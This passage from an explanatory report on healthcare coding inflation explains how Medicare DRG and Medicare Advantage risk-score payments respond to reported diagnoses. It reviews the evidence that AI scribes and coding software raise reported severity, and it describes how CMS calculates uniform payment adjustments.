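# Uniform Payment Cuts and Case-Level Audits as Responses to AI-Driven Coding Inflation

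## How reported codes set payment, and what counts as gaming

Coding inflation is a rise in the number or severity of the diagnoses that hospitals, doctors and insurers report, beyond any change in how ill their patients are. It raises spending because many payers pay more for patients with more, or more severe, recorded diagnoses. The problem is as old as these payment systems, but software that drafts clinical notes and searches old records for missed diagnoses has lately made it very easy to add a code. Payment regulators, the public bodies that set the rules and rates, have two standard responses: cut everyone's payment by the same percentage, or check individual cases against the medical record and recover payments the record does not support.

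Most of the evidence comes from Medicare, the US federal insurance program for elderly and disabled people, and from the agency that runs it, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS). In traditional Medicare, the government pays hospitals and doctors directly. In Medicare Advantage, it pays a private insurer a monthly amount for each enrollee, and the insurer pays for the care. Medicare Advantage covered 55 percent of eligible people in 2025, and its plans are projected to receive $615 billion in 2026, according to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a yearly report from MedPAC, the independent commission that advises Congress.

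### Why payers pay for severity

A flat price per patient is simple, but it gives hospitals a reason to choose patients who cost less to treat. A hospital that receives the same sum for every concussion earns the most on mild ones. Economists call choosing low-cost patients cherry-picking and avoiding costly ones lemon-dropping. *Cherry Picking and Upcoding in Hospital Reimbursement*, by Savva, Debo and Shumsky, traces how Medicare responded over three decades by adding price categories, so that patients within each category would cost roughly the same. In 1983 concussion had two categories, and the one for patients with complications paid 33 percent more.

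The temptation is stronger for an insurer, which collects its monthly payment before any care takes place. If payments were not adjusted for health, a plan would do best by enrolling only the healthiest people. Although his research documents the weaknesses of this adjustment, economist Michael Geruso said in UT Austin's *Upcoding Inflates Medicare Costs in Excess of 2 Billion* (2015), "It solves a real problem."

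Every boundary between payment categories that protects costly patients also gives the payee a reason to report patients in the higher-paying category.

### The price of a hospital stay

Under CMS's *Inpatient Prospective Payment System (IPPS)*, the price of a stay is based on the average national resource use for similar patients, not on what the particular patient cost. Reported codes determine which patients count as similar. The hospital reports a principal diagnosis, the main problem that required the stay, and up to 24 secondary diagnoses, which cover conditions the patient arrived with and complications that developed later. A program called the Grouper uses these diagnoses and any procedures to assign the stay to a diagnosis-related group (DRG).

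MedPAC's *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2024) reports 346 base groups for fiscal 2026. CMS splits most of them into two or three, depending on whether the patient also had a complication or comorbidity (a second condition alongside the main one) or a major one, for a total of 772 groups. Each group has a weight, its expected cost relative to the average stay. The payment is a base rate times this weight, with further adjustments for local wages, teaching and other circumstances.

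For example, CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v43.0 Definitions Manual* sorts simple pneumonia stays by whether they include a major complication or comorbidity and, if not, whether they include an ordinary one. One qualifying code is enough to meet either test. The fiscal 2026 base rates are $6,753 for operating costs and $524 for capital, $7,277 in total. The weights below come from Kentucky Medicaid's *Inpatient Hospital*, a state price list that reproduces the federal figures. The payments are for a hospital in an area of average wages with no special add-ons.

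| Simple pneumonia | Weight | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| No complication or comorbidity | 0.6285 | $4,574 |
| At least one complication or comorbidity | 0.8059 | $5,865 |
| At least one major complication or comorbidity | 1.3144 | $9,565 |

One ordinary secondary diagnosis adds $1,291, or 28 percent, while a major one adds $4,991 and more than doubles the payment. Once a major diagnosis is coded, further codes add nothing. Some groups, such as fainting, have a single weight, so a complication code doesn't raise the hospital's payment for those stays.

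These dollar amounts change every year, and CMS also re-estimates the weights annually. IHA's *Medicare IPPS Final Rule* (2026), a summary from the Illinois hospital association, lists base rates of $6,848.98 and $540.03, in force since October 2026. The three-way split for pneumonia is the same in CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v44.0 Definitions Manual*, which covers fiscal 2027.

### The risk score of an enrollee

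Medicare Advantage uses codes differently, paying the insurer a base amount multiplied by each person's risk score. CMS builds the score from a regression on traditional Medicare data that estimates how much each condition and demographic trait adds to expected cost. Each condition in the model has its own factor, and a person's factors add up to the score. The average beneficiary scores 1.0 by definition.

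In *Brief for Appellants*, filed in the insurer Humana's suit against the health department, government lawyers Shumate, Raab and Shaw give the example of an 80-year-old man who lives outside an institution and does not qualify for Medicaid, the program for people with low incomes. Under the 2023 factors, his age and sex add 0.556 to his score, diabetes without complications adds 0.105 and rheumatoid arthritis adds 0.421. The total is 1.082, so the insurer receives 108.2 percent of the base amount. Without the diabetes code, the score would be 0.977. If the base were $1,000 a month, the diabetes code would add $105 a month, or $1,260 a year, regardless of how much care he used. CMS has since phased in a new model with different factors, and the agency cuts every Medicare Advantage score by 5.9 percent, but an added condition still raises the payment in the same way.

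A hospital with one major complication on the claim doesn't need to look for another, but an insurer has a reason to look for a fourth or fifth condition, because each one with its own factor adds to the score.

### What a rise in codes is made of

When the average weight or score rises from one year to the next, patients may be sicker, coders may be recording real conditions they used to leave out, or payees may be reporting unsupported codes, meaning codes that the medical record does not back up. Usually all three contribute.

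A payer should want to pay more for sicker patients and nothing for unsupported codes. Fuller recording is harder to judge, because it can lead to overpayment even when the patient has the condition and the rules allow the payee to report it. For example, two people in identical health may each have five conditions. One is in traditional Medicare, where the doctor has little reason to list everything and records three. The other is in a private plan that makes sure all five reach the claim. Their care costs the same, but CMS sets the price of each condition using people like the first and pays the insurer for people like the second, so it overpays.

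Even if five is the true number, the list leads to overpayment, but only because doctors in traditional Medicare record diagnoses less fully. The objection that nobody should lose money for an accurate list therefore has some force. If those doctors recorded just as fully, CMS's regression would spread the same spending over more codes and each factor would shrink. (Re-estimating the factors on newer data is called recalibration.) Until that happens, the extra payment buys no extra care that the patient needed. MedPAC likewise holds that the price is too high, whatever the causes of higher coding in private plans.

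Claims data cannot show which part is which, because a claim includes the codes but not the chart. Three pneumonia stays can reach CMS as the same claim for the middle category in the table. The first patient had a complication that coders would have reported in any year. The second had a complication that the hospital's coders would have skipped five years ago. The third had no complication that the record supports. Identifying the third requires reading the chart. Distinguishing the first from the second is harder, because it requires knowing how the hospital would have coded the same chart under its old habits. MedPAC concedes that separating the causes is often impossible with available data. Even the chart comes from the party that gets paid, which matters more once software drafts it.

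Estimates of the problem's size depend on what they count. CMS has estimated that unsupported diagnoses in Medicare Advantage cost over $10 billion a year, a figure that Shumate and colleagues cite in arguing the government's side. MedPAC measures coding intensity, the number and severity of codes for people in the same health, so its estimate also includes more complete recording of real conditions. It projects that the excess left after the 5.9 percent reduction will cost $22 billion in 2026. The two estimates overlap and use different methods, so they can't be added together.

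### Upcoding, optimization and fraud

"Upcoding" is the loosest term in this area. Many economists use it for any shift of patients into higher-paying codes, whether or not the codes are accurate. Auditors and lawyers more often mean a code that goes beyond what the record supports. The two definitions produce very different totals, and much of the public argument about upcoding consists of people citing one total against the other.

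Gaming is a wider term that means changing what one reports in order to receive more payment, with no matching change in the patient or the care. It includes legal optimization, in which every submitted code is correct. For example, a hospital that trains its doctors to write down every complication, or an insurer that searches charts for every reportable condition, may be gaming the payment system in this way.

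An insurer may report a diagnosis only when the medical record supports it. Otherwise it must repay the money, whether it reported the diagnosis by mistake or on purpose. Fraud also depends on the payee's state of mind. The False Claims Act, the main US statute against cheating the government, covers anyone who knowingly submits false claims, including those who deliberately avoid learning whether the claims are false.

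Chart reviews show how close these categories can be. In a chart review, an insurer has a vendor or an AI system search old records for unreported diagnoses. Each diagnosis it finds may be real and well documented, but the same records will also show that some codes already submitted have no support. Whistleblowers have sued insurers under the False Claims Act over "one-way" reviews that added codes and never deleted any. The health department's inspector general found that in 2017 insurers obtained $2.7 billion for diagnoses that came only from chart reviews and had no link to any treatment, including vascular disease in people whose records showed no care for it. Some of those people surely had vascular disease, and the inspector general said only that the payments may be a concern if the diagnoses are inaccurate or unsupported.

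### The evidence before AI

In 1984, soon after Medicare's DRG prices took effect, the program paid hospitals more per patient than it had projected because the reported mix of cases had shifted toward higher-paying groups. In *The Medicare Case Mix Index Increase*, Carter and Ginsburg (1985) tried to separate the effects of changes in medical practice, patients' needs and coding. The coding changes were already known as "DRG creep".

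The best early measurement is in *How Much Change in the Case Mix Index Is DRG Creep?* (Carter, Newhouse and Relles, 1990). The researchers had a nationally representative sample of 7,887 Medicare charts recoded to find how much of the rise in the average DRG weight between 1986 and 1987 reflected more complex patients. More complex patients accounted for about two-thirds of the rise. Most of the remaining third came from more complete coding, and some came from changes in the Grouper program. The researchers concluded that most of the extra $1 billion paid to hospitals appeared justified.

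*Has DRG Creep Crept Up?* (Carter, Newhouse and Relles, 1991) examined the rise between 1987 and 1988, which came to 3.3 percent and cost $1.5 billion. True change accounted for only half of it, and coding and administrative practice for the rest. The true share had been two-thirds a year earlier, so it is risky to estimate that share once and apply it to later years.

Neither study could show that money was the cause. Prices normally follow costs, so when the price for a group rises, its patients may also have become harder to treat. *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (Dafny, 2005) avoids this problem by studying a 1988 Medicare price change that was unrelated to any change in costs. About 40 percent of DRG codes then came in pairs, and the better-paid code in each pair covered patients who had complications or were aged 70 or over. Analysts had found that older patients without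 complications cost about as much as younger ones, so Medicare dropped the age rule. This left only complicated cases in the top codes. Their prices rose by 11 percent on average, and prices for the bottom codes fell by 6 percent, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) summary *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* (2011).

A wider payment gap between top and bottom codes should not affect how often hospitals report complications if they code without regard to price. Dafny followed a 20 percent sample of Medicare hospital stays from 1985 to 1991 and found that hospitals moved patients into the top codes, especially where the gap had widened most. For-profit hospitals responded more strongly. The shift brought in an estimated $330 million to $425 million a year. Dafny found little evidence that hospitals admitted more patients in the affected groups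 or treated them more intensively. Hospitals did spend the extra money on patient care, which counts in their favor, but they spread it across all groups, which does not help a payer trying to buy particular care for particular patients.

In *Upcoding*, Geruso and Layton (2020) studied coding by private insurers. Different people choose private plans and traditional Medicare, so comparing the two groups' scores would not isolate the effect of coding. They instead tracked average scores across whole local markets as private enrollment grew. Switching programs does not change how ill an area's population is, so a rise in the average score as people switch reflects a change in coding. They estimated that the same person generates a score 6 to 16 percent higher in a private plan than in traditional Medicare. Scores were highest at the most integrated insurers, such as physician-owned ones, where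 the party that gains from a code is close to the one that records it.

More recent hospital data point the same way. *Upcoding Linked to Up to Two-Thirds of Growth in Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges* (Crespin et al., 2024) studied five states and adjusted statistically for changes in patients and case mix. Without the charts, however, this method has trouble separating better documentation from unsupported codes, and the "two-thirds" in the title is an upper limit.

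These findings conflict less than they seem to. Carter and colleagues asked whether a second coder reading the same chart would agree. Dafny, and Geruso and Layton, asked whether coding changes when only payment changes. Both answers can be yes, since a hospital can respond to a price by recording complications that its patients really have. Research from before AI firmly establishes that reporting responds to payment, but determining how much of that response is false requires reading the records.

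### Two responses and how to judge them

Each response deals with a different portion of the rise. A uniform adjustment cuts payment to every payee by the same percentage, sized to offset an estimated average rise in coding. A case-level audit compares a sample of reports with the underlying records and recovers payments the records do not support, sometimes by extrapolation, which applies the sample's error rate to all of the payee's cases. Either can be judged by its accuracy (whether payment afterwards matches what the payee's patients should cost), its fairness (whether the loss falls on those whose coding caused it) and its effect on incentives (how much the next extra code still earns). A uniform adjustment can offset both fuller recording and unsupported codes, but it does not distinguish careful payees from aggressive ones. An audit can make that distinction, but it corrects only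 unsupported codes, so it leaves in place fuller recording, which made up most of the creep in the 1986–87 charts.

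## How AI tools raise reported severity

Recording a diagnosis used to require a doctor to write it down and a coder to find it in the chart, and an insurer that wanted more diagnoses had to pay people to reread old records. Software now does much of this work, and hospitals have adopted it quickly. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, cite a fall 2024 survey of 43 nonprofit hospital respondents. Sixty percent were testing or had deployed tools that listen to visits, and 45 percent were testing or deploying software that assigns codes without a human coder.

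### From the visit to the claim

An AI scribe listens to a visit and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor or a human scribe would otherwise write. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* describes how the software picks out the clinically relevant parts of the conversation, arranges them in the patient's record and extracts symptoms, diagnoses and medications. Some products also suggest billing codes.

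The doctor is supposed to review the draft before signing it, and usually nobody else who was in the room checks it. Wong's *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (2026) reports that notes get longer while the time spent on them falls only modestly. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) summarizes a randomized trial at UCLA that compared two commercial scribes with usual practice among 238 physicians. One scribe cut the time spent in the note by 9.5 percent, and the other had no significant effect. Both kept producing clinically significant inaccuracies, according to Xi's *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (2026). A doctor who signs without reading closely will pass some of these on. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, therefore urge health systems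 to switch off automatic acceptance and make doctors actively review every diagnosis and billing element.

A fuller note supports a higher price. For an office visit, the doctor bills one of several levels, based on either the complexity of the medical decisions or the total time. Suppose a doctor renews a blood-pressure drug and also discusses the patient's well-controlled diabetes. Two stable chronic conditions and a prescription decision justify level 4. If the doctor is in a hurry and writes down only the blood pressure, the note supports level 3. An AI scribe working from the conversation records both conditions, so the note supports level 4. Trilliant Health puts the difference between adjacent levels at roughly $10 to $40.

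Human coders used to search charts, lab results and clinical notes for reportable diagnoses. Coding software scans the same material, including what the scribe has written, along with the list of the patient's known problems. It then proposes further diagnoses or a more severe combination of codes, which can move a hospital stay into a higher-paying DRG. In many hospitals a coder still accepts or rejects the proposals, but fully autonomous products remove that step for some claims. Coders may not diagnose, so when a low hemoglobin value suggests anemia that no doctor has recorded, they have to ask the doctor whether the patient had it. Coders had time to do this for only a few promising charts, but software can check every value for every patient and prompt the doctor each time.

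Prompting doctors to add diagnoses predates AI. Dai and colleagues point out that hospitals have long used alerts in their electronic records to do this. Newer software can also read free text, so it finds conditions that nobody entered as structured data.

Chart-mining software searches existing medical records for diagnoses. A hospital can run it before billing. A Medicare Advantage insurer can run it months after the visit, in place of the nurses and coders who used to read the charts. An employee of the insurer or its vendor may then confirm that the record contains the diagnosis, but the doctor who saw the patient usually isn't involved. This check can show that someone once recorded the condition, but it doesn't establish that the patient has it now.

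At every step, the person who confirms the result works for the party that benefits from the code, or for that party's contractor. The payment system determines which party benefits. Under fee-for-service payment, Dai and colleagues explain, richer documentation brings money directly to doctors and hospitals. In Medicare Advantage, it raises the insurer's payment, and doctors gain only if their contracts share the increase. Vendors use these gains to sell their products. Wennberg and colleagues found one scribe company that advertises an additional $13,000 per clinician a year, and a coding company that promises a five-to-one return from the first day.

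### Measurements from hospital claims

The largest measurement so far uses Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers' commercial hospital claims from April 2022 through March 2025. Wennberg and colleagues, who work with the insurers' data company, Blue Health Intelligence, kept only the DRGs that have severity tiers and counted a stay as complex if the hospital reported at least one complication or comorbidity. They then identified the tenth of hospitals where the share of complex stays had grown fastest.

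They looked more closely at one diagnosis, anemia from acute blood loss, in women who had just given birth. They compared hospitals where the rate of this code had grown by 30 percent or more with all other hospitals, and checked the code's use against blood transfusions, which claims record reliably.

| Share of stays (percent) | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, fastest-growing tenth of hospitals | 46.8 | 59.8 |
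| Complex, other hospitals | 51.2 | 55.4 |
| Postpartum anemia, fast-growing hospitals | 4.0 | 12.3 |
| Transfusion after birth, same hospitals | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Postpartum anemia, other hospitals | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| Transfusion after birth, same hospitals | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Across plans with about 62 million members, inpatient cost per member rose about 9 percent from 2023 to 2024. Wennberg and colleagues attribute about a fifth of that rise to coding intensity, or a little under 2 percentage points. They put the extra cost of the anemia code in maternity care at $22 million over the study period. (The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, a summary for the public, gives the same sum for a single year.)

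To calculate the one-fifth figure, the researchers took what the insurers paid in 2024–25 and subtracted what they would have paid if the mix of complex and ordinary stays had not changed since 2022–23. This removes the effect of higher prices, but it counts any real increase in how sick patients were as a change in coding.

Wennberg and colleagues also say that the fastest-growing tenth of hospitals drove much of the rise, but the numbers only partly support this. Sorting hospitals by growth guarantees that the top group will have grown most. If the hospitals were of equal size, the top tenth's 13-point increase would account for only about a quarter of the total, because the other nine-tenths added 4 points each. The fast growers' rise from below the other hospitals to above them is more telling.

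The link to AI is weaker than the link to coding. The researchers did not measure which hospitals used which tools. They relied on timing, surveys and press releases, and the timing fits their case poorly. They describe 2022–23 as a baseline before significant adoption, yet at the fastest-growing hospitals the complex share had already reached 50.3 percent by early 2023. By the end of that year it was 54.2 percent, more than halfway to its final level. Something was raising these hospitals' codes before most of them could have had the new software. The association's summary adds only one hospital known to have adopted AI. Its complexity rating rose 6.7 percent after it announced the switch, compared with 0.9 percent elsewhere in its state, but the summary does not explain why the analysts chose this hospital.

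The evidence on anemia is better because it includes some charts. The fast-growing hospitals added about twenty diagnoses for every extra transfusion. Transfusion is a crude test, since doctors treat many milder cases with iron. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, a rebuttal from coding specialists, also accuses the insurers of misreading the rules for reporting an additional diagnosis, which allow a hospital to report a condition that its staff evaluated or monitored but did not treat. RACmonitor also objects to the association's statement that each secondary diagnosis lets a hospital bill more, and the objection is correct for a stay already in its top tier.

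One Blue Cross plan audited maternity charts at a hospital system that was among the largest national outliers. The system had raised its use of the anemia code from 2.9 percent of maternity stays in 2022 to 23.5 percent in 2024. The plan's reviewer found that fewer than 20 percent of the audited cases met established clinical criteria. The reviewer was an obstetrician employed by the plan, and the sample size was not stated, but more complete recording of real anemia would not easily explain a failure rate above 80 percent. The system was an extreme case, however, and the plan did not establish that AI had proposed the codes.

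In September 2026 the association published a larger estimate of $942 million in added costs from 2023 to 2025. About 70 percent came from secondary diagnoses that moved claims into higher-paying categories, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). Anemia was again the main example, this time after major bowel surgery. The association says software can easily detect such diagnoses because they can rest on a single laboratory value. Its officials have been more cautious about the cause than the wording of its headlines. Luke Chalker, its head of data science, told CNBC that many factors contribute and that AI tools are "playing a role." Razia Hashmi, its vice president of clinical affairs, conceded "an element of correct coding" but thought technology-assisted upcoding more likely, according to Muoio's *Hospitals' use of AI coding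 tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (2026).

### Office visits with and without a comparison group

Trilliant Health, a health-data company, used a national claims database to track billing for doctors' visits from 2018 to 2024 at six large health systems that had publicly announced AI scribes. The share of visits billed at the two highest levels rose at all six. For new patients, the share rose by 13.5 to 19.5 percentage points, reaching 80 percent at one system. For established patients, it rose by about 7 to 12 points.

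These numbers provide little evidence about the effect of scribes, because the study has no comparison group and most of its seven years passed before scribes were common. The rules for choosing a visit level also changed in 2021. Doctors no longer had to document a full history and examination to reach a high level, and could rely on the complexity of their decisions or on total time. Trilliant Health's earlier national analysis found that the most common high-level code for established patients rose from 38.5 to 45.0 percent of visits in doctors' offices between 2018 and 2023. This 6.5-point rise across offices generally suggests that much of the adopters' increase would have happened without scribes. High-level billing also rose between 2021 and 2024, after the rules had changed, for every category of diagnosis among established patients, but doctors may still have been getting used to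 the new rules in those years.

Trilliant Health concludes that fraud is unlikely because it would require a conspiracy among vendors or among doctors at unrelated systems. This argument is reasonable for fraud, but it doesn't rule out gaming. Six systems that face the same price list and buy similar software can raise their codes in parallel without coordinating, and each can stay within the rules.

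Isolating the effect of scribes requires a comparison with doctors who did not get them. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) who gained access to a scribe with 867 who did not, over 1.2 million visits from January 2023 to April 2025. The study used a difference-in-differences design, which takes the change in the adopters' billing and subtracts the change among the others over the same weeks. The effect of a new billing rule or a bad flu season cancels out because it affects both groups. The two groups' billing had moved in parallel before adoption, as the method requires.

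Medicare prices doctors' services in relative value units. Adopters billed 0.04 more of these units per visit, worth about $1.30 at the Medicare rate the researchers used. They also saw 0.80 more patients a week. In total, they billed 1.81 more units a week, worth $3,044 a year for each physician. UCSF gives the rise in visits as 2.8 percent, which implies a baseline of roughly 29 visits a week. On that basis, higher billing per visit accounts for about 1.1 of the 1.81 units and extra visits for the rest, although the margins of error are wide.

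The effect is real but small, and the study's estimate could be too high or too low. Physicians volunteered, so adopters may already have been inclined to change how they billed, which could overstate the effect. The researchers also counted physicians as adopters from the day they got access, whether or not the scribe ran at a given visit, which would understate its effect where it did run. Insurers denied adopters' claims no more often, but this is weak evidence that the coding was accurate, because insurers rarely read the note when deciding on a claim. Holmgren and colleagues say they cannot tell accurate coding from upcoding.

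Vendors and their customers report much larger gains. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) cites a health system where top-level visits by established patients rose 5 percent and visits one level below rose 7 percent after it installed a scribe. Revenue rose by $1,004 per provider per month, four times the UCSF figure. That number comes from a study of customers of the scribe vendor Suki. Dai and colleagues cite Riverside Health in Virginia, where doctors' billed work rose 11 percent and risk-score diagnoses per visit rose 14 percent, as reported through the vendor Abridge. At Texas Oncology, documented diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit. Part of the gap with UCSF may be real, since commercial insurers pay more than Medicare and some products lead to higher codes than others. But most of these reports come from satisfied customers chosen by the companies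 that sell the products.

In January 2026, PHTI, a nonprofit institute that assesses health technology, invited leaders of health systems, insurers, technology companies, investment firms and federal agencies to a workshop where they could speak without attribution. PHTI concluded from the workshop that providers' use of AI is raising billing intensity and medical spending. Insurers at the workshop described an immediate rise when a provider started using the tools, though PHTI notes that claims data do not yet show the full effect.

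*Health plans say AI is pushing healthcare costs higher* (Olsen, 2026) describes a PwC survey in which nearly 70 percent of insurers ranked providers' AI documentation and coding tools among the top three forces inflating costs. Insurers could be expected to say this, but the claim carries more weight from providers and investors because it runs against their interest. PHTI's director, Caroline Pearson, told Advisory Board (2026) that both groups agreed with insurers in private that scribes are "increasing coding intensity," though hers is a secondhand account. PHTI leaves open whether the added codes are accurate, but holds that they raise costs even if they are.

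### The hospitals' reply

Hospitals reject the insurers' account. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the claims unsubstantiated and attributes the rise to an older population with more chronic disease, the move of simpler care out of hospitals, and changes in coding rules. It adds that clinicians decide the level of care and that hospitals have a legal duty to code correctly. The association has as much at stake as the insurers. Some insurers now automatically pay high-level visits at a lower level, and the fact sheet is partly an argument against that practice.

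The average case mix of hospital patients rose about 5 percent between 2019 and 2024. The rise alone doesn't show whether patients became sicker, because case mix is the average DRG weight, which more intensive coding would also raise. When Carter and colleagues had charts from the 1980s recoded, they found that real changes in patients explained between half and two-thirds of the rise in case mix. If that held today, hospitals would be right about most of the increase, but insurers would still have grounds to object to the remaining third to half.

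Aging does not easily explain why, in the Blue Cross data, the complex share rose 13 points in one group of hospitals and 4 in the rest within three years. Those patients have commercial insurance, so most are under 65, and age changes slowly. The move of simple care to outpatient clinics better explains the broad 4-point rise, but it does not apply to childbirth, which has stayed in the hospital.

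The change in visit rules is the association's strongest point, and it makes the Trilliant Health figures much weaker evidence. The change does not apply to the hospital claims, which follow separate rules.

Others on the fact sheet's side argue that hospitals used to under-code, though the fact sheet itself does not. In *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026), vendors say their tools correct years of under-documentation. Trilliant Health also argues that doctors billed too little, citing incomplete notes and fear of the False Claims Act.

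The Blue Cross figures partly support this. The hospitals where the anemia code grew fastest started at 4.0 percent, half the rate of the others, which is consistent with under-coding. Catching up with the others would explain about half of their increase, but their rate rose to 12.3 percent, against 8.2 percent elsewhere. Either these hospitals now report cases that their peers leave out for good reason, or the other hospitals still miss a third of their cases.

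### Which part of the rise AI enlarges

AI can do little to change how sick patients are, which is one of the three sources of rising codes. A scribe that frees time for more visits may change which patients are seen, but the effect on visits at UCSF was small.

AI most plausibly raises reported severity by making records more complete. AI scribes write down conditions that a busy doctor would have skipped, and coding software finds lab values that a coder had no time to look for. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University who is on neither side of the dispute, told CNBC that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate and were missed by earlier coding, but that some conditions raise the payment without affecting the patient's care. The UCSF comparison supports this mechanism for office visits, where the effect was about a dollar a visit. The evidence for hospital stays is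 circumstantial because no study has yet compared many hospitals known to use these tools with similar hospitals that don't.

The effect on risk scores is the least certain. Riverside recorded 14 percent more risk-score diagnoses per visit, but that would not raise scores by 14 percent, because each condition counts only once a year. An extra diagnosis raises a patient's score only if the condition would otherwise have gone unrecorded all year.

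AI probably adds unsupported codes too, through errors by AI scribes and diagnoses based on a single abnormal value. The only direct evidence is the audit of maternity charts at a hospital system chosen as an extreme case. The audit shows that unsupported codes can accumulate quickly at one hospital system, but it can't be used to estimate a national rate.

Recoding a sample of charts, as Carter and colleagues did, would separate these parts better than claims data can. But if a scribe wrongly added a condition to the note, a second coder reading the note would agree with the code, so recoding would miss the error. This problem did not matter in the 1980s. Dai and colleagues propose random checks of the signed note against the audio of the visit, which would catch the error wherever the recording still exists.

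## How a uniform payment cut is calculated

A regulator can cut payments to offset coding inflation without knowing which codes are wrong. It needs an estimate of how much the average has risen and a rule for removing that amount from everyone's payment. In Medicare Advantage, CMS has three tools for this. Normalization divides every risk score by the average score in traditional Medicare, so that a general rise in scores doesn't raise payments. The coding adjustment takes a further percentage off the scores of private plans, because they record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare does. Recalibration uses newer data to re-estimate how much each condition should add to the score.

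### From a raw score to a payment

Suppose an enrollee's age, sex and diagnoses add up to a raw score of 1.20. For 2027, CMS divides this by 1.079, the normalization factor in CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026), which gives 1.112. It then multiplies the result by 0.941, a 5.9 percent cut, to get 1.047. On a base of $1,000 a month, the insurer receives $1,047 instead of $1,200.

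Normalization corrects for drift in the average risk score. CMS scales each risk model so that the average person in traditional Medicare scores 1.0 in a chosen base year. After that, the average drifts because the population changes and doctors record more diagnoses. Under the current model, V28, the average was 0.992 in 2022 and 1.045 in 2025. The base payment already covers the expected cost of the average person, so CMS would pay for the same cost twice if it let the average score rise above 1.0.

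CMS sets rates before the year begins, so it has to forecast the average. It fits a straight line to the averages for 2022 to 2025. The line is at 1.018 at the midpoint of those years and rises by 0.0175 a year, so the forecast for 2027, three and a half years later, is 1.079.

CMS had proposed fitting a line through five years of scores, starting in 2021, which gives a factor of 1.083. Commenters objected that scores were still recovering from the pandemic in 2021, so including that year would treat a rebound as a trend. CMS dropped 2021, although it also reported that scores in traditional Medicare had risen 2 percent from 2024 to 2025 and that the shorter line assumes growth of only 1.6 percent a year after that. It expects to return to five years of data for 2028. Dropping 2021 lowers the factor, which raises every payment by a little under 0.4 percent, or roughly $2 billion across the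 program.

Normalization tracks traditional Medicare only, so it does not correct for private plans whose scores rise faster. CMS expects Medicare Advantage scores to grow 2.5 percent in 2027. The coding adjustment is supposed to correct for the difference between private plans and traditional Medicare. Congress has required one since 2010, and CMS set it at 3.41 percent for each year through 2013. The law then set a minimum of about 4.9 percent for 2014, rising to about 5.9 percent in 2018, where it stays until CMS builds a risk model from the private plans' own data. CMS may cut more than the minimum, but MedPAC notes that it never has.

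The adjustment applies to the whole risk score, including the part based on age and sex, which coders cannot inflate. Some commenters asked CMS to exempt that part, and CMS answered that the law requires it to adjust risk scores. The adjustment also stays the same size even though the gap it offsets changes from year to year.

Recalibration changes how much each condition adds to payment relative to the others, and a condition's factor tends to shrink when doctors in traditional Medicare start recording it more often. V28 uses diagnoses from 2018 and spending from 2019. For 2027, CMS proposed to re-estimate it using diagnoses from 2023 and spending from 2024. The factors for lung and kidney conditions would have fallen by 14.3 percent on average, those for neurological conditions would have risen by 13 percent, and those for diabetes would not have changed.

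Besides recalibrating the model, CMS can remove conditions from it, as it did with V28, which it phased in from 2024 to 2026. *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage* (Adler, Feyman and Ippolito, 2026) explains that V28 dropped about 2,000 diagnosis codes that insurers could most easily report for patients who were no sicker.

Normalization and the coding adjustment reduce the payment for an extra code but don't eliminate it. KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), a guide from a health policy research organization, gives the example of a 73-year-old man whose insurer finds morbid obesity in a chart review. The diagnosis adds 0.186 to his raw score. The 2027 factors reduce that increase to 0.162, which is worth about $1,950 a year to an insurer with a base payment of $12,000.

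### How MedPAC estimates the excess

To set the coding adjustment correctly, CMS would have to know what plan enrollees would have scored in traditional Medicare. Nobody can observe that, so analysts need a comparison group.

MedPAC assumes that people who match on age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and whether they live in an institution have the same illnesses on average in traditional Medicare and Medicare Advantage. It uses traditional Medicare data to calculate an expected risk score for each group, then counts any excess in plan enrollees' actual scores as coding intensity. It counts no excess for people new to Medicare, because their scores do not depend on diagnoses.

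By this method, plan scores in 2022 were 17 percent above the expected level. CMS's cut applies to the inflated score, so it removes 5.9 percent of 1.17, or about 7 points, and leaves a gap of about 10. If scores are too high by a fraction *g*, a cut of *g* / (1 + *g*) would close the gap completely. MedPAC projects a gap of 10.3 percent for 2026, which would call for a cut of 9.3 percent.

These projections can change substantially within a year. In March 2025 MedPAC projected a gap of 16.4 percent for 2025, but a year later it lowered that estimate to 12.5 percent. About 1.8 points of the revision came from the first actual scores under V28, which lowered the gap more than MedPAC had assumed. Another 1.8 came from slower growth in coding after the pandemic, and the rest from a technical change. The revision was about as large as the excess that MedPAC now expects to remain in 2026 after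 the cut. An adjustment based on the March 2025 projection would have cut payments too much, by MedPAC's later estimate.

### Two figures for 2022

A January 2026 paper in *Health Affairs Scholar* by Albanese, Aramanda, Brooks and Klomp gives a much smaller figure. Chris Klomp is the director of Medicare at CMS. According to a commentary on the paper by Adler and colleagues, the excess left for 2022 after the 5.9 percent cut was only 1.5 to 2.0 points, compared with MedPAC's figure of 10.

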